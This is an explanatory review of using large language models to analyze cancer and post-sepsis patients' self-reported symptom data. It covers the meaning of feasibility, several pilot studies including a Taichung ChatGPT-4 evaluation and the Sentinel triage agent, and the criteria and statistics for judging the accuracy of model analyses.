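# Acting on language-model analyses of patient symptom data: feasibility, review and accountability in clinical teams

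## From a patient's symptom report to a clinical decision

People under treatment for cancer, or recovering from a serious infection, spend most of their illness at home. Between visits, the clinic learns about them mainly from symptom data, which patients report or measure themselves outside an examination. These data include questionnaire scores, hospital app messages, telephone calls, weights and temperatures. For about two decades, researchers have tested collecting them with fixed forms and simple alarm rules. A newer idea is to have a large language model (LLM), a program that answers a prompt by producing likely text, analyze the data and recommend what to do next. The clinical team must then decide whether a nurse, dietitian or doctor may act on that text, and after what checks.

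### How a report reaches the clinic

A patient-reported outcome is a measurement of someone's health that comes directly from that person. It is called an electronic patient-reported outcome, or ePRO, when the patient enters it on a digital form. *Identification of meaningful individual-level change thresholds for worsening* lists the eleven questions, covering seven symptoms, that patients answered each week in PRO-TECT, a large American cancer trial. Patients reported how often they had pain, how bad it was and how much it interfered with daily life, but only how often they vomited.

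Software then compares the answers with a rule. Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Online Symptom-Monitoring Tool Improves Survival for Those Undergoing Chemotherapy for Metastatic Cancer* describes the rule used at this New York cancer centre. Patients graded each symptom from 0 (absent) to 4 (disabling), and a nurse received an e-mail when any grade reached 3 or had risen by at least two points since the previous report. This software is already a form of clinical decision support, which gives staff information or advice about a particular patient when they have a decision to make. It also does crude triage, sorting patients by how urgently they need attention.

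Clinics ask patients to report their symptoms because care teams would otherwise miss many of them. Basch, Charlot and Dueck (2020) report in *Population‐level evidence of survival benefits of patient‐reported outcome symptom monitoring software systems* that care teams fail to detect up to half of their patients' symptoms. Clinicians also record symptoms as milder than patients do, according to *Longitudinal Patterns of Symptoms in Patients Undergoing Chemotherapy*.

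### Why staff cannot read it all

Collecting symptom reports creates work for the staff who must read them. *Electronic Patient-Reported Outcome Monitoring With Alert-Based Interventions in Metastatic Breast Cancer* (Karsten, Gebert and colleagues, 2026) describes the German PRO B trial, in which 456 women in the monitored group received a form of 51 to 57 questions every week. They returned 24,180 follow-up forms, containing more than a million answers. The software raised 3,019 alerts, about one for every eight forms, and staff had to telephone the patient within 48 hours. Of the 2,559 alerts that led to contact, 48.5% needed no intervention, and the alerts did not show staff in advance which ones these were.

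Breidenbach, Hage and colleagues (2026), in *Providers' perspectives on implementing alert-based patient-reported outcome monitoring*, interviewed 15 staff from 12 of the trial's centres. Some could not see at first glance which answers had set off an alert. One had cut back enrolment because the number of alerts was stressful. Most found the effort small compared with other studies, but 11 of the 15 were study nurses, and one of them said she and her colleagues coped because they had office time to process alerts. Doctors on her unit did not always get through their e-mail, and she doubted that ward nurses would have the time. The interviews took place in mid-2022, before the trial team made the alert rule more sensitive, so the workload may well have grown afterwards.

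### One report in five steps

An invented case helps show where an LLM might be used. A woman is having chemotherapy for bowel cancer. On Monday she grades her nausea 3, up from 1 the week before. Her home scale shows 61 kg, down from 64 kg a fortnight earlier. In the free-text box she writes that she has kept little down since Friday and feels dizzy when she stands up.

The New York rule would raise an alert on the nausea score in these entries but ignore the sentence about dizziness, because the rule handles only numbers. An LLM can process the sentence too, and it can turn a recorded call to a triage line, such as the Duke Cancer Institute's, into written entries. At this stage, the nurse needs to check that the data are complete and belong to the right patient, and that the patient used the same scale both times.

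The LLM then writes a summary, such as "Nausea up from 1 to 3 in a week, weight down 3 kg in two weeks, little intake since Friday, dizzy on standing." Anyone with the form can check this line by line. The nurse does so and also looks for anything the summary left out.

Interpretation goes beyond what is recorded on the form. An LLM could suggest dehydration from vomiting caused by the chemotherapy, which fits the symptoms, but a blocked bowel or an infection might also fit. To tell them apart, a nurse would need to phone the patient and ask questions that aren't on the form, such as whether she has passed stool or has a fever. A doctor would then need to assess her, perhaps with an examination. A dietitian would want to know how much of the lost weight is fluid and how much is due to weeks of poor eating. The summary and the interpretation together make up the analysis.

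A recommendation covers what should happen and how soon, for instance "telephone today, review anti-sickness medicine, refer to dietitian". The clinician weighs it against information that may not have been in the prompt, such as the patient's kidney function or the fact that she lives alone an hour from the hospital.

The nurse then calls the patient, the doctor changes a prescription or brings her in for fluids, or the dietitian adjusts her diet. An LLM may draft the message to her and, if the hospital has connected it to its systems, may also send the message or book the appointment. This is the first step that changes anything for the patient, but mistakes made in earlier steps affect it. If the summary leaves out her dizziness, a careful doctor can reason soundly from it and still put off the call until Thursday.

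### How an LLM writes an analysis

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its developers train it on a very large body of text, adjusting the program's internal numbers, often billions of them, until it estimates well which token comes next. To write an answer, the program calculates a probability for every possible next token, selects one of the likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats. Further training on example answers and human ratings steers the output towards text that people find useful. In a clinic, the prompt contains the patient's scores and messages and an instruction such as "describe any change since last week", and the analysis is the program's continuation of that prompt. Because tokens are usually selected partly by chance, a second run on the same data may produce a different analysis.

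An LLM writes fluently whether or not the content is right. "Weight down 3 kg" and "weight down 5 kg" read equally well, so the nurse has to check the patient's form to see which is correct. "No fever" is so common in clinical notes that an LLM may write it about a vomiting patient even when nobody has asked her about fever. A junior doctor who has not understood a case tends to present it haltingly, but readers who rely on that cue will misjudge an LLM. Developers can reduce the errors, for example by having ordinary software do the arithmetic or by making the LLM point to the entry behind each statement. The nurse still needs to check the entry, however well the sentence is written.

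### Who decides, and when

Clinics can divide the work between model and staff in three ways, which differ in when a human judgement comes.

The model's role may be limited to informing a clinician. It presents a summary or a ranked list alongside the original reports, and the clinician forms her own view and decides. This keeps most of the judgement with staff and probably saves them the least time.

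Under a draft-and-approve arrangement, the model drafts a referral or a reply to the patient, and a clinician must approve it before it leaves the clinic, so the clinician's work shifts from writing to checking. This safeguard depends on how carefully the clinician checks the draft. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence that it is wrong, can lead clinicians to approve drafts with little scrutiny.

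Under later checks, the model sends the advice or assigns the urgency itself, and staff then review a log or a sample. If the invented patient has a blocked bowel and an automatic message on Monday evening advises taking small sips, a nurse who reads the log on Tuesday can correct the advice only after the patient has followed it overnight.

These distinctions can become unclear in daily practice. Suppose a model ranks forty patients' reports, nominally to inform a nurse who has time to call ten of them. If the nurse calls the top ten, the ranking has in effect determined that the other thirty don't get a call. How staff use the output therefore matters more than its stated purpose.

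### Monitoring depends on the response

The early cancer trials of ePRO monitoring used fixed forms and alert rules, with no LLM. Basch, Deal and colleagues assigned 766 patients on chemotherapy in New York to report 12 symptoms or to receive usual care (*Symptom monitoring with patient-reported outcomes during routine cancer treatment*, 2015). Quality of life improved in 34% of the reporting group and 18% of the usual-care group, and fewer patients in the reporting group visited an emergency room (34% against 41%). A follow-up, *Overall Survival Results of a Trial Assessing Patient-Reported Outcomes for Symptom Monitoring* (Basch, Deal and colleagues, 2017), found median survival of 31.2 months with reporting and 26.0 months with usual care. Nurses had answered 77% of alerts with a concrete step, such as advice by telephone, a medicine or a change of chemotherapy dose. However, the trial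 covered a single centre, and its original plan did not include the survival analysis. *Two-Year Survival Comparing Web-Based Symptom Monitoring vs Routine Surveillance Following Treatment* (Denis, Basch and colleagues, 2019) also found a survival benefit in a French lung cancer trial, but the trial had only 133 patients.

The larger PRO-TECT trial did not reproduce the survival gain. In *Symptom monitoring with electronic patient-reported outcomes during cancer treatment*, Basch, Schrag and colleagues (2025) report a hazard ratio of 0.99 among 1,191 patients at 52 practices, where 1 means no difference in survival. But monitored patients made fewer emergency visits over a year (an average of 1.02 against 1.30), and their physical function took longer to deteriorate (a median of 12.6 months against 8.5). In PRO B, fatigue after six months was 5.4 points lower with monitoring, above the 3.3-point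 threshold for clinical importance. Karsten and colleagues urge caution about this result because patients gave their starting scores after random assignment and more of the control group dropped out.

There is little direct evidence on how much of the benefit comes from the response to a symptom report and how much from filling in the form. Perry, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the Effectiveness of Electronic Patient-Reported Outcomes in People With Cancer*, pooled trials and found a modest gain in quality of life. They suggest that alerts to clinicians and tailored advice to patients may account for some of this gain, but only one of their 15 trials had a group that filled in forms the clinic never saw.

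The ACCOMPLISH trial shows that a prompt response is not enough. *Remote Monitoring Approaches to Reduce Readmissions After Infection and Sepsis* (Yende, Talisa and colleagues, 2026) compared usual care with four monitoring schemes in 1,286 adults who had come home after sepsis or a lower respiratory infection, including COVID-19. Each scheme paired a short or long questionnaire, sent twice a week, with either a standard nurse team or an enhanced team that included nurse practitioners who could diagnose and treat. None of the schemes improved the main outcome, the number of days alive and at home in the first 90. The odds ratios ranged from 0.86 to 1.01, with values above 1 favouring monitoring, and all the credible intervals included 1.

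Nurses responded to more than 94% of alerts, so neglected alerts do not explain this result. Only 529 of the 887 patients assigned to monitoring enrolled in it, but the estimates were similar when the researchers looked only at those who took part. Two other explanations look stronger. The first is that usual care was good. Most patients received a telephone call in the first week, and 78.9% of those in the health system's own insurance plan had a primary care visit within 30 days. The second is that the response to an alert often offered patients nothing new. Patients who had triggered an alert told interviewers that follow-up mostly meant a referral to primary care or the emergency department.

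Monitoring appears to have harmed patients aged 65 and over. Hospitals readmitted 29.7% of those in usual care, 38.6% of those with the enhanced team and 47.9% of those with the standard team. Yende and colleagues suspect that alerts may have led clinicians to send people back to hospital. The trial appraisal site Critical Care Reviews points out that some of those readmissions may have got patients urgent treatment in time, since nobody judged whether each one was avoidable.

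ACCOMPLISH tested monitoring, not LLMs, so it cannot show whether an LLM would help. The questionnaires produced about six alerts for every ten completed forms, and the nurses dealt with nearly all of them, so faster reading alone would have changed little. To improve a service like this one, an LLM would have to identify the patients who needed action, or help staff find a better response than sending patients to the emergency department.

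## What feasible means, and what an oncology pilot tested

Researchers who try an LLM on patient data often conclude that the approach is feasible. A nurse deciding whether to act on the output could easily take "feasible" to mean more than the researchers meant.

The usual definition of feasibility in health research comes from *Defining Feasibility and Pilot Studies in Preparation for Randomised Controlled Trials* (Eldridge, Lancaster and colleagues, 2016), which drew on a survey of trial researchers and an international expert meeting. Researchers run a feasibility study to find out whether something can be done, whether to proceed with it and, if so, how. A pilot study is a feasibility study in which they run a future study, or part of one, on a smaller scale. Both come before the trial that measures whether patients benefit, so a good result can justify running that trial but can't replace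 it.

Clinic staff also judge feasibility when they decide whether to adopt a new practice. In *Psychometric assessment of three newly developed implementation outcome measures*, Weiner, Lewis and colleagues (2017) distinguish feasibility from acceptability and appropriateness. A practice is feasible if staff can carry it out fairly easily with the time, money and effort they have, acceptable if it suits someone's needs and preferences, and appropriate if it suits the problem and the norms of the workplace. A nurse may find a compulsory practice unacceptable because it undercuts her autonomy, even if she has plenty of time for it. People still associate the three ideas closely. When 63 researchers and mental health professionals sorted questionnaire items among them, the resulting factors correlated at 0.77 to 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect match. Someone who calls a tool feasible in a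 survey may therefore partly mean that she likes it.

Shore, Hwang and Wang (2026) use the word much more broadly. *Evaluating the Feasibility of Technology-Based Interventions in Disability and Rehabilitation* lists 13 dimensions of feasibility, including safety, acceptability, impact on patients and technical performance, which covers accuracy. This is a sensible checklist for developers, but a study that examines only two of the dimensions can still be called a feasibility study. The narrow, practical meaning is more useful to a clinical team because it leaves the other questions open.

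### Six properties that can come apart

Suppose a clinic wants an LLM to analyze each Monday's symptom forms. The clinic would like six properties in this arrangement, but the arrangement could have some without the others.

- Feasible: staff can run it with what they have. A clerk exports the forms in five minutes and the analyses arrive before the nurses start telephoning, but the model describes a patient who has lost 3 kg as stable.
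- Accurate: the analysis matches the forms and its medical content is right. One model gets every line right but needs an hour of a data manager's time per patient, and the clinic has no data manager.
- Acceptable: the people who use it are content to do so. The nurses like the clear, polite drafts and haven't noticed that these leave out dizziness.
- Safe: nobody comes to harm through it. The analyses go into a folder that nobody opens, so they can't hurt anyone or help anyone.
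- Beneficial: patients do better than they would have done without it. The model reports a fever that the patient never had, the nurse telephones to ask about it, and she discovers a blocked bowel in time. The patient has gained from a mistake, which is not something a clinic can plan on.
- Legally permitted: the law allows this use. The hospital has completed all the paperwork for a product that loads so slowly that the nurses have gone back to reading the forms.

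### The Taichung pilot

In *AI-Enhanced Healthcare* (2024), Liao, Chu and colleagues at China Medical University Hospital in Taichung, Taiwan, set out to assess the feasibility of using OpenAI's ChatGPT-4 to analyze electronic patient-reported outcome (ePRO) data. Patients reported side effects on a website twice a week. They entered their weight and temperature, scored pain, mood and quality of life from 1 to 5, and graded symptoms such as nausea, diarrhoea and fatigue from none to severe.

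The pilot included 30 consecutive patients who had completed at least four weeks of reports between September and December 2023. Eight had breast cancer, seven had head and neck cancer and the remaining 15 had one of seven other cancers. Ten had stage IV disease. Twenty were having chemotherapy, eight of them with radiotherapy. Requiring four weeks of reports excluded patients who had stopped sooner, some of whom may have been too ill to continue.

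For each patient, the researchers removed identifying details, then copied and pasted the reports from a spreadsheet into a new conversation on OpenAI's website. They asked ChatGPT-4 to act as an oncologist, analyze the changes in the side-effect data and give detailed suggestions for improvement, written in Traditional Chinese. They repeated the prompt in separate conversations with "dietitian" and "nurse" in place of "oncologist", which produced 90 responses. The prompt was the same for every patient and contained no treatment guideline or explanation of which changes should count as urgent.

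Two oncologists, two oncology dietitians and two oncology nurses then each evaluated all 90 responses with the patients' data in front of them, giving 540 evaluations, 180 for each simulated role. They scored each response from 0 (very poor) to 10 (very good) on eight criteria. Three criteria covered content (completeness, accuracy and minimal risk to the patient) and two covered tone (empathy and emotional support). For the other three, the reviewers predicted how well the response would improve communication with patients, reduce strain on staff and help patients understand their disease.

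The table gives the mean score for each role, with the lowest and highest single scores in brackets.

| Criterion | As oncologist | As dietitian | As nurse | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 7.3 (4 to 10) | 7.2 (6 to 10) | 7.3 (5 to 9) | 0.881 |
| Accuracy | 7.6 (3 to 9) | 7.7 (4 to 9) | 7.7 (0 to 9) | 0.149 |
| Minimal risk | 9.4 (7 to 10) | 9.2 (7 to 10) | 9.5 (7 to 10) | 0.507 |
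| Empathy | 5.0 (0 to 9) | 6.0 (4 to 9) | 5.4 (1 to 10) | 0.187 |
| Emotional support | 4.8 (0 to 9) | 5.9 (2 to 9) | 5.3 (0 to 10) | 0.101 |
| Communication with patients | 6.7 (1 to 9) | 7.3 (2 to 9) | 7.0 (1 to 9) | 0.242 |
| Less strain on staff | 7.2 (1 to 10) | 7.6 (2 to 10) | 7.8 (1 to 10) | 0.197 |
| Patients' health literacy | 6.9 (2 to 10) | 7.6 (2 to 10) | 7.3 (3 to 10) | 0.08 |
| Average of the eight | 6.85 | 7.31 | 7.16 | not reported |

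### What the scores support

The pilot answers the first part of Eldridge and colleagues' question fairly clearly. In 2024, someone could paste four weeks of symptom reports into a language model and get back an analysis that six experienced clinicians mostly rated acceptable or better. The researchers did this for patients with nine kinds of cancer, using one short prompt and no special software.

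A working clinic would also need a secure way to link each analysis to the right patient, because staff can't call a patient whose name has been removed. Liao and colleagues point out that ChatGPT-4 was not designed to comply with HIPAA, the American health privacy law. Although they call the study a pilot, they describe no larger study of which it is a small version, so in Eldridge and colleagues' terms it is a feasibility study but not a pilot.

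The scores for minimal risk, with means of 9.2 to 9.5 and none below 7, are hard to reconcile with the scores for accuracy. At least one reviewer gave a response in the nurse role 0 for accuracy, and must therefore have given the same response at least 7 for minimal risk. The mistake may have been harmless, or a score may have been entered wrongly. But the reviewers may also have judged only whether the advice on the page could hurt someone, which advice to eat small meals and take short walks rarely does. A reviewer who does this will miss the danger that an analysis overlooks a patient's decline and nobody makes a necessary telephone call.

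No one treated a patient based on a response, so harm could not be observed in the study. The figures are six people's opinions about what might have happened, although Liao and colleagues write of the "minimal patient harm observed".

One of the published responses shows how easily a reviewer can miss a mistake. ChatGPT-4, in the role of a nurse, was analyzing symptom reports from a patient with nasopharyngeal cancer. It wrote that pain had peaked on 6 and 12 December, with a score of 3, but also that pain management appeared effective from 8 to 30 December, with scores stable at 2. The 12 December peak falls within that stable period. The data it received also included no record of painkillers, so it had no basis for judging how well they worked. An oncologist, a dietitian and a nurse rated the response 8, 8 and 9 for accuracy. ChatGPT-4 answered in Chinese and the published text is in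 English, so the translation may have introduced the contradiction over dates. Even so, a nurse skimming the summary would think the patient's pain was being managed well.

A more serious gap appears in the study's limitations, where Liao and colleagues mention "issues with the misidentification of worsened ePRO side effects" but don't report how many of the 90 responses had this fault, how severe the missed symptoms were, or whether the model overlooked real declines or reported false ones. Detecting worsening symptoms is the main reason to analyze these reports. A clinic might reasonably go on to a larger test if the model made this error in one of the 90 responses, but should stop if it made it in 20, and the average scores don't show which number is closer to the truth.

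The study also did not set success criteria in advance. Shore and colleagues describe such criteria as a common feature of feasibility studies, and without them almost any result can look encouraging. Liao and colleagues describe averages of 6.85 to 7.31 as "acceptable" to "good", but the study does not establish that 7 is good enough for a nurse to rely on. If the reviewers had also scored analyses written by nurses, without knowing who or what had written each one, readers could have seen whether 7.7 for accuracy is better or worse than ordinary practice. The claim about workload rests on the reviewers' scores for reduced strain, and nobody measured whether reading and checking a response was faster than reading the form.

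The comparison between roles supports a weaker conclusion than Liao and colleagues suggest. They used analysis of variance (ANOVA), which estimates how often chance alone would produce differences as large as those in the table if the three roles truly scored the same. None of the eight differences reached the usual threshold of p < 0.05, but this doesn't show that the roles perform equally well. For emotional support, the dietitian role scored more than a point higher than the oncologist role on a scale from 0 to 10, and a test with only 30 patients could easily fail to detect a real difference of that size. To show that the roles perform equally well, the researchers would have had to decide beforehand what size of gap was too small to matter, and then show that the true gap was smaller.

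For the same reason, the study can't support Liao and colleagues' suggestion that ChatGPT-4 may be particularly suited to dietetics. They suggest this because the dietitian role had the highest average score, but its lead over the other two roles comes entirely from the scores for tone and predicted effects. On completeness, accuracy and risk taken together, it scored slightly lower than both. Liao and colleagues also praise ChatGPT-4 in the abstract for empathy and support, which were the two lowest-scoring criteria in every role.

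All these scores come from the GPT-4 period, so they are weak evidence of how a current model would perform. The gaps in the study's design matter more today, because a study of a newer model would leave a clinic just as unsure if it also had no pass mark, no comparison and no count of missed declines.

### What later studies called feasible

Three later projects each filled one of these gaps. None of them tested quite the same task.

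In Taichung, the model had to identify which changes mattered. *RECOVER* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a system for monitoring people at home after surgery for gastrointestinal cancer, left much of that decision to clinical staff. An LLM asks the patient questions through a smart speaker, and further LLM steps extract the answers and write a summary. Staff see the results on a dashboard that lists the most serious cases first and links each symptom to the conversation it came from.

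Three doctors and two patient coordinators helped design it over seven half-hour sessions. They chose 13 questions and decided how severe to rate a "yes" to each symptom question. Any difficulty breathing counts as most severe, even if the patient rates it 1 out of 10, because stoical patients play down symptoms that need urgent attention. The staff also objected when a draft version told a simulated patient that she was "maintaining well". Yang and colleagues report that one staff member called this an assessment, "which the bot is not supposed to do".

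Early versions often skipped the remaining questions on the written list when a patient said "I'm feeling great". The developers then made the model mark the status of every question before each turn, which raised coverage from 56% to about 94% with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The system was meant to catch surgical complications, but it still left roughly one question in 16 uncovered.

The main claim for RECOVER is that people find it usable. Four staff members tried the dashboard on a video call, with one scripted patient, and gave it an average of 93.75 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. Five patients gave the speaker 85. All four staff strongly agreed that the system could support their monitoring work, but two of them rated the conversation's safety for patients unfavourably. Usability is part of feasibility, but no patient took the speaker home and no nurse worked through a morning's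 list of real patients, so the study doesn't show how many warnings the system would raise or who would have time to answer them.

The Taichung study also had no human answers to compare with the model's. Barbaric, Benseler and colleagues (2026) collected human answers in *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis*. Their tool uses a young patient's medical record, treatment preferences and published guidelines to suggest up to two drug plans, which the patient then discusses with a doctor. Three specialists in childhood arthritis, working in Canada and the Netherlands, wrote their own recommendation for each of ten past cases and then scored the model's output.

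They rated 97% of the outputs acceptable for safety, 70% for the appropriateness of the treatment and 60% for factual consistency. The model chose the same combination of drug classes as each specialist in only one case out of ten, but the specialists matched each other in only one case or none. Without an agreed reference standard, we can't tell from low agreement whether a recommendation is bad or reflects a reasonable difference of opinion.

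The specialists' comments are more informative. In three of the five cases that they scored lowest for facts or treatment, the model recommended methotrexate on the grounds that it had worked before. The specialists pointed out that it had worked in combination with a biologic drug, and they wanted stronger treatment. Yet the average safety score was acceptable in all five cases so, as in Taichung, advice that could leave someone undertreated was not rated unsafe.

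Barbaric and colleagues claim "preliminary feasibility" for a support tool that a doctor oversees, and they warn against treating the results as evidence that it is ready to recommend treatment on its own. They base this claim on the safety ratings, the scores for taking preferences into account and the views of 34 patients who saw a demonstration. Of these patients, 52% answered "maybe" when asked whether the tool would help them choose a medicine. These results are mostly evidence of acceptability and of safety as judged by experts. It is still unknown whether the tool fits into a clinic appointment, because no one used it during one.

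Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, came closest to testing feasibility in the practical sense. A tumour board is a meeting at which specialists agree on a cancer patient's treatment. At the university hospital in Mainz, Germany, the researchers gave the files of 17 current patients to two small models, gemma-3-12b and gpt-oss-20b, running on an ordinary laptop so that no data left the hospital. The board reached its decision as usual before seeing the models' output. The ethics committee had required this order and allowed the board to change its decision only if a model raised something the board had overlooked or misjudged.

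The board changed its recommendation for one patient out of 17, adding an examination because one of the models had flagged an incidental finding on a scan that no one had followed up. Preparing a case took around 15 minutes, including a check for missing information, which a doctor does anyway. Discussing the output added a few minutes to the meeting. Buhr and colleagues conclude that using LLMs in the board's workflow is feasible. Their claim is better supported than those of the other studies, because staff used the models in a real meeting and could estimate how long it took. They did not test whether the patient benefited from the extra examination.

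Their results also show that a feasible system can produce unsafe advice. Board members flagged potentially hazardous information in 27% of their ratings of gemma-3-12b and 17% of their ratings of gpt-oss-20b. Some outputs overlooked earlier radiotherapy recorded in the file, and one treated a biopsy as an operation to remove the tumour. For seven patients, gpt-oss-20b gave no clear treatment recommendation and asked for more tests.

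These figures are much less reassuring than the scores of 9.2 to 9.5 for minimal risk in Taichung. The task must explain part of the gap, since choosing cancer treatment leaves more room for serious error than suggesting ways to ease side effects. The models also differed, and the wording of the question probably matters. Buhr and colleagues asked for a yes or no, and their definition of a hazard included anything that could lead to a delayed diagnosis or inappropriate treatment. A missed decline would count under that definition, whereas a reviewer in Taichung could give the same omission a high score because the printed advice was harmless.

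Patients in Mainz had some protection from the hazardous advice because eight to twelve specialists had already agreed on a plan before seeing the advice and could reject it within minutes. A nurse who reads the model's analysis before looking at the patient's form has no plan of her own to compare it with.

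## Criteria for judging an analysis

A nurse can check one analysis against the patient's form, but before a clinic relies on a model, someone has to check its analyses for many patients and report how often it was wrong, and in what way. Medical licensing exam results are a poor substitute for this check. LLMs score almost perfectly on these exams, but *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) warns that such tests don't reflect the complexity of clinical practice.

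### Eight criteria

An analysis of a patient's form is faithful if every statement in it appears in the patient's data or follows from them. For the invented woman with bowel cancer described earlier, whose weight had dropped from 64 to 61 kg, "weight down 3 kg" follows by subtraction, but "no fever" is unsupported because nobody asked her about fever. Assessors measure faithfulness by splitting the analysis into single statements, checking each for support and reporting the share that have none. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a comparison of two models that write hospital discharge instructions, uses much the same test, treating clinical information as hallucinated if the reference text neither contains nor implies it.

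Assessors check completeness in the opposite direction, starting from the form. They list the findings that any analysis of it must contain, ideally before reading the model's version, and count the ones that are missing. Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York argue in *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (2025) that checking the source by hand is still the only way to find omissions. They give the example of bleomycin, a chemotherapy drug that can leave a patient's lungs sensitive to high levels of oxygen for life. A summary written before an operation could endanger the patient by omitting past bleomycin treatment, even if every line in it were correct.

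Correct urgency means that the analysis puts the patient in the right time band, such as "call within the hour" or "call this week". Assessors count undertriage and overtriage separately because a missed emergency is far more harmful than an unnecessary telephone call. An analysis can get the urgency right and still recommend an inappropriate action. For example, a model might correctly advise a call today but suggest a laxative for a woman who may have a blocked bowel. Several actions are often reasonable, so a fair test needs clinicians to write down in advance which ones they would accept and which would be dangerous.

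Consistency is the easiest criterion to measure. Assessors run the same data through the model several times and count how often the urgency or the main finding changes. Consistent results aren't evidence of accuracy, since a model that labelled every patient "stable" would be perfectly consistent.

An analysis should also indicate how likely each of its statements is to be right. If the model gives probabilities, assessors can check whether about 80% of the statements marked 80% likely turn out to be right. If it only uses words such as "probably", they can check whether hedged statements are wrong more often than plain ones. Clegg and colleagues suggest having several automated evaluators judge the same output, with a human reviewing it when they disagree. This approach doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence.

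Assessors check whether a model performs equally well across patient groups by comparing its error rates by age, sex, ethnicity or language, which requires enough patients in each group to detect a difference. They can also change one detail and keep everything else the same. *Same child, different risk* describes prompts in which a model must choose which of two ten-year-olds is more likely to become obese, when the children differ only in the group they belong to. If the model keeps choosing one group, only the group label can explain it. This method can miss problems that come from how people write, such as a model misreading patients who describe symptoms in their second language.

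The last criterion is usefulness to staff. Assessors can time the work with and without the model, including the time spent checking its output, and see whether staff make different decisions. Few assessors have done this. *Large language models in healthcare*, a scoping review, found that most published time savings came from controlled tasks and that checking the output can cancel them out.

### Ratings and counted errors

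Many studies, including the Taichung pilot, ask clinicians to rate their overall impression. These ratings are quick to collect and suit qualities that are hard to count, such as clarity and tone, but they are a poor measure of how often a model makes mistakes.

*A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a study of treatment recommendations for stroke, reports both safety scores and error rates. A system that combines several LLM steps received a mean clinical safety score of 4.01, against 3.70 for a model working alone. The combined system also had a mean hallucination rate of 20.6% and an omission rate of 24.5%. The safety scores correctly show that the combined system was better, but few readers would guess from them that its errors were so common.

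Studies in some fields still rarely count a model's hallucinations or errors. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* reviewed 11 studies and found that only two had done so. One reported that GPT-4 had invented three scores on a standard memory test and LLaMA-2 had invented 27. A clinic can learn much more from these counts than from two average ratings.

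An analysis that reports a count should state a clear denominator. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences in clinical notes written by LLMs. The clinicians found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences and judged 44% of these hallucinations significant. If errors occurred independently at this rate, about one in four notes of 20 sentences would contain at least one hallucination, so a developer could truthfully advertise either 1.47% of sentences or about 25% of notes.

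Someone also has to decide what counts as an error. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions* gives examples of omissions and hallucinations but no rates, because its researchers found these errors too difficult to label reliably. Some teams use a second LLM to count errors, which makes large tests practical. Clegg and colleagues point out that studies consistently find these judges unreliable when the task requires specialist knowledge.

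### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

Urgency is easier to score than free text because it has only a few possible values. *From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung and colleagues, 2026) tests Sentinel, an LLM agent that triages vital signs measured at home. An agent is an LLM that can use software tools in several steps before it answers. Sentinel runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and has 21 tools for looking up information such as a patient's diagnoses, medicines, earlier readings and clinical notes.

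The main test used 500 readings of blood pressure, blood oxygen or weight from 340 patients of AnsibleHealth, an American company that monitors people with chronic illnesses. Sentinel rated each reading as an emergency (contact within an hour), urgent (contact within a day), something to monitor (review within 14 days) or not an issue. Three clinicians from a panel of six independently graded each reading, and their majority vote was the reference standard. All three disagreed on 33 readings, which left 467.

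Kim and colleagues then grouped emergency and urgent readings together as "actionable".

| | Clinicians: actionable | Clinicians: not actionable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel: actionable | 92 | 52 | 144 |
| Sentinel: not actionable | 12 | 311 | 323 |
| Total | 104 | 363 | 467 |

Sensitivity is the share of cases needing action that the system finds, here 92 of 104, or 88.5%. Specificity is the share of the other cases for which it correctly raises no alert, 311 of 363, or 85.7%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, 92 of 144, or 63.9%. A nurse who works through the alerts will notice the false ones, but not the 12 missed cases unless someone looks for them.

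Positive predictive value also depends on how many patients need action. In this sample, 22% did. Suppose another clinic receives 1,000 reports, of which only 50 need action. With the same sensitivity and specificity, Sentinel would find 44 of the 50 and raise about 136 false alarms, so only about a quarter of its alerts would be right. The share needing action can vary a lot even within one company. Sentinel rated 33.2% of the readings in the main test as urgent or worse, but in a separate sample of 100 readings, only 10.4% of its ratings were that high.

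Kim and colleagues also tried a set of fixed alarm thresholds on the same 467 readings. The thresholds caught 102 of the 104 actionable cases, ten more than Sentinel, but raised 148 false alarms, compared with 52 for Sentinel. Whether having fewer false alarms justifies missing those ten cases depends on what was wrong with the patients and on how many calls the staff can make.

Sentinel found 23 of the 24 emergencies (95.8%), but with so few cases, the true rate could be quite different. The 95% confidence interval, calculated with the widely used Wilson method, runs from about 80% to 99%. A system that truly missed one emergency in five would still find at least 23 out of 24 in about one of every 30 such tests. Sentinel labelled 56 readings as emergencies, and 23 of those labels were correct.

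Across all four levels, Sentinel overtriaged 105 readings (22.5%), rating them higher than the clinicians' majority did, and undertriaged 38 (8.1%). These rates weight every step between levels equally, so confusing "monitor" with "not an issue" counts as much as confusing "emergency" with "urgent".

The comparison with individual clinicians is less convincing than it first looks. Kim and colleagues scored each clinician, and Sentinel, against the other two clinicians who had graded the same reading. They conclude that Sentinel beat every clinician at finding both emergencies and actionable cases. But one nurse practitioner found 20 of 21 actionable cases, one more than Sentinel, though they did badly on emergencies. Each clinician's emergency score also rests on only five to nine cases.

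The clinicians worked from prepared summaries and spent a median of between 7 and 28 seconds on each reading, while Sentinel spent a median of 94.5 seconds searching the records. The clinicians might have done better if they had been responsible for a real patient. Their quick judgements also make up the reference standard, so any carelessness affects both their measured performance and Sentinel's.

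All 11 authors, including the six clinicians, list an affiliation with AnsibleHealth, which paid for the study. They used old data, and no decision about a patient's care depended on Sentinel's ratings. They tested Sentinel on vital signs, so the results don't show whether it would correctly interpret a message from a patient who has "kept little down since Friday".

### Where the right answers come from

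All these percentages depend on the reference standard, which researchers usually take from the majority view of experts, the medical record or what happened to the patient later.

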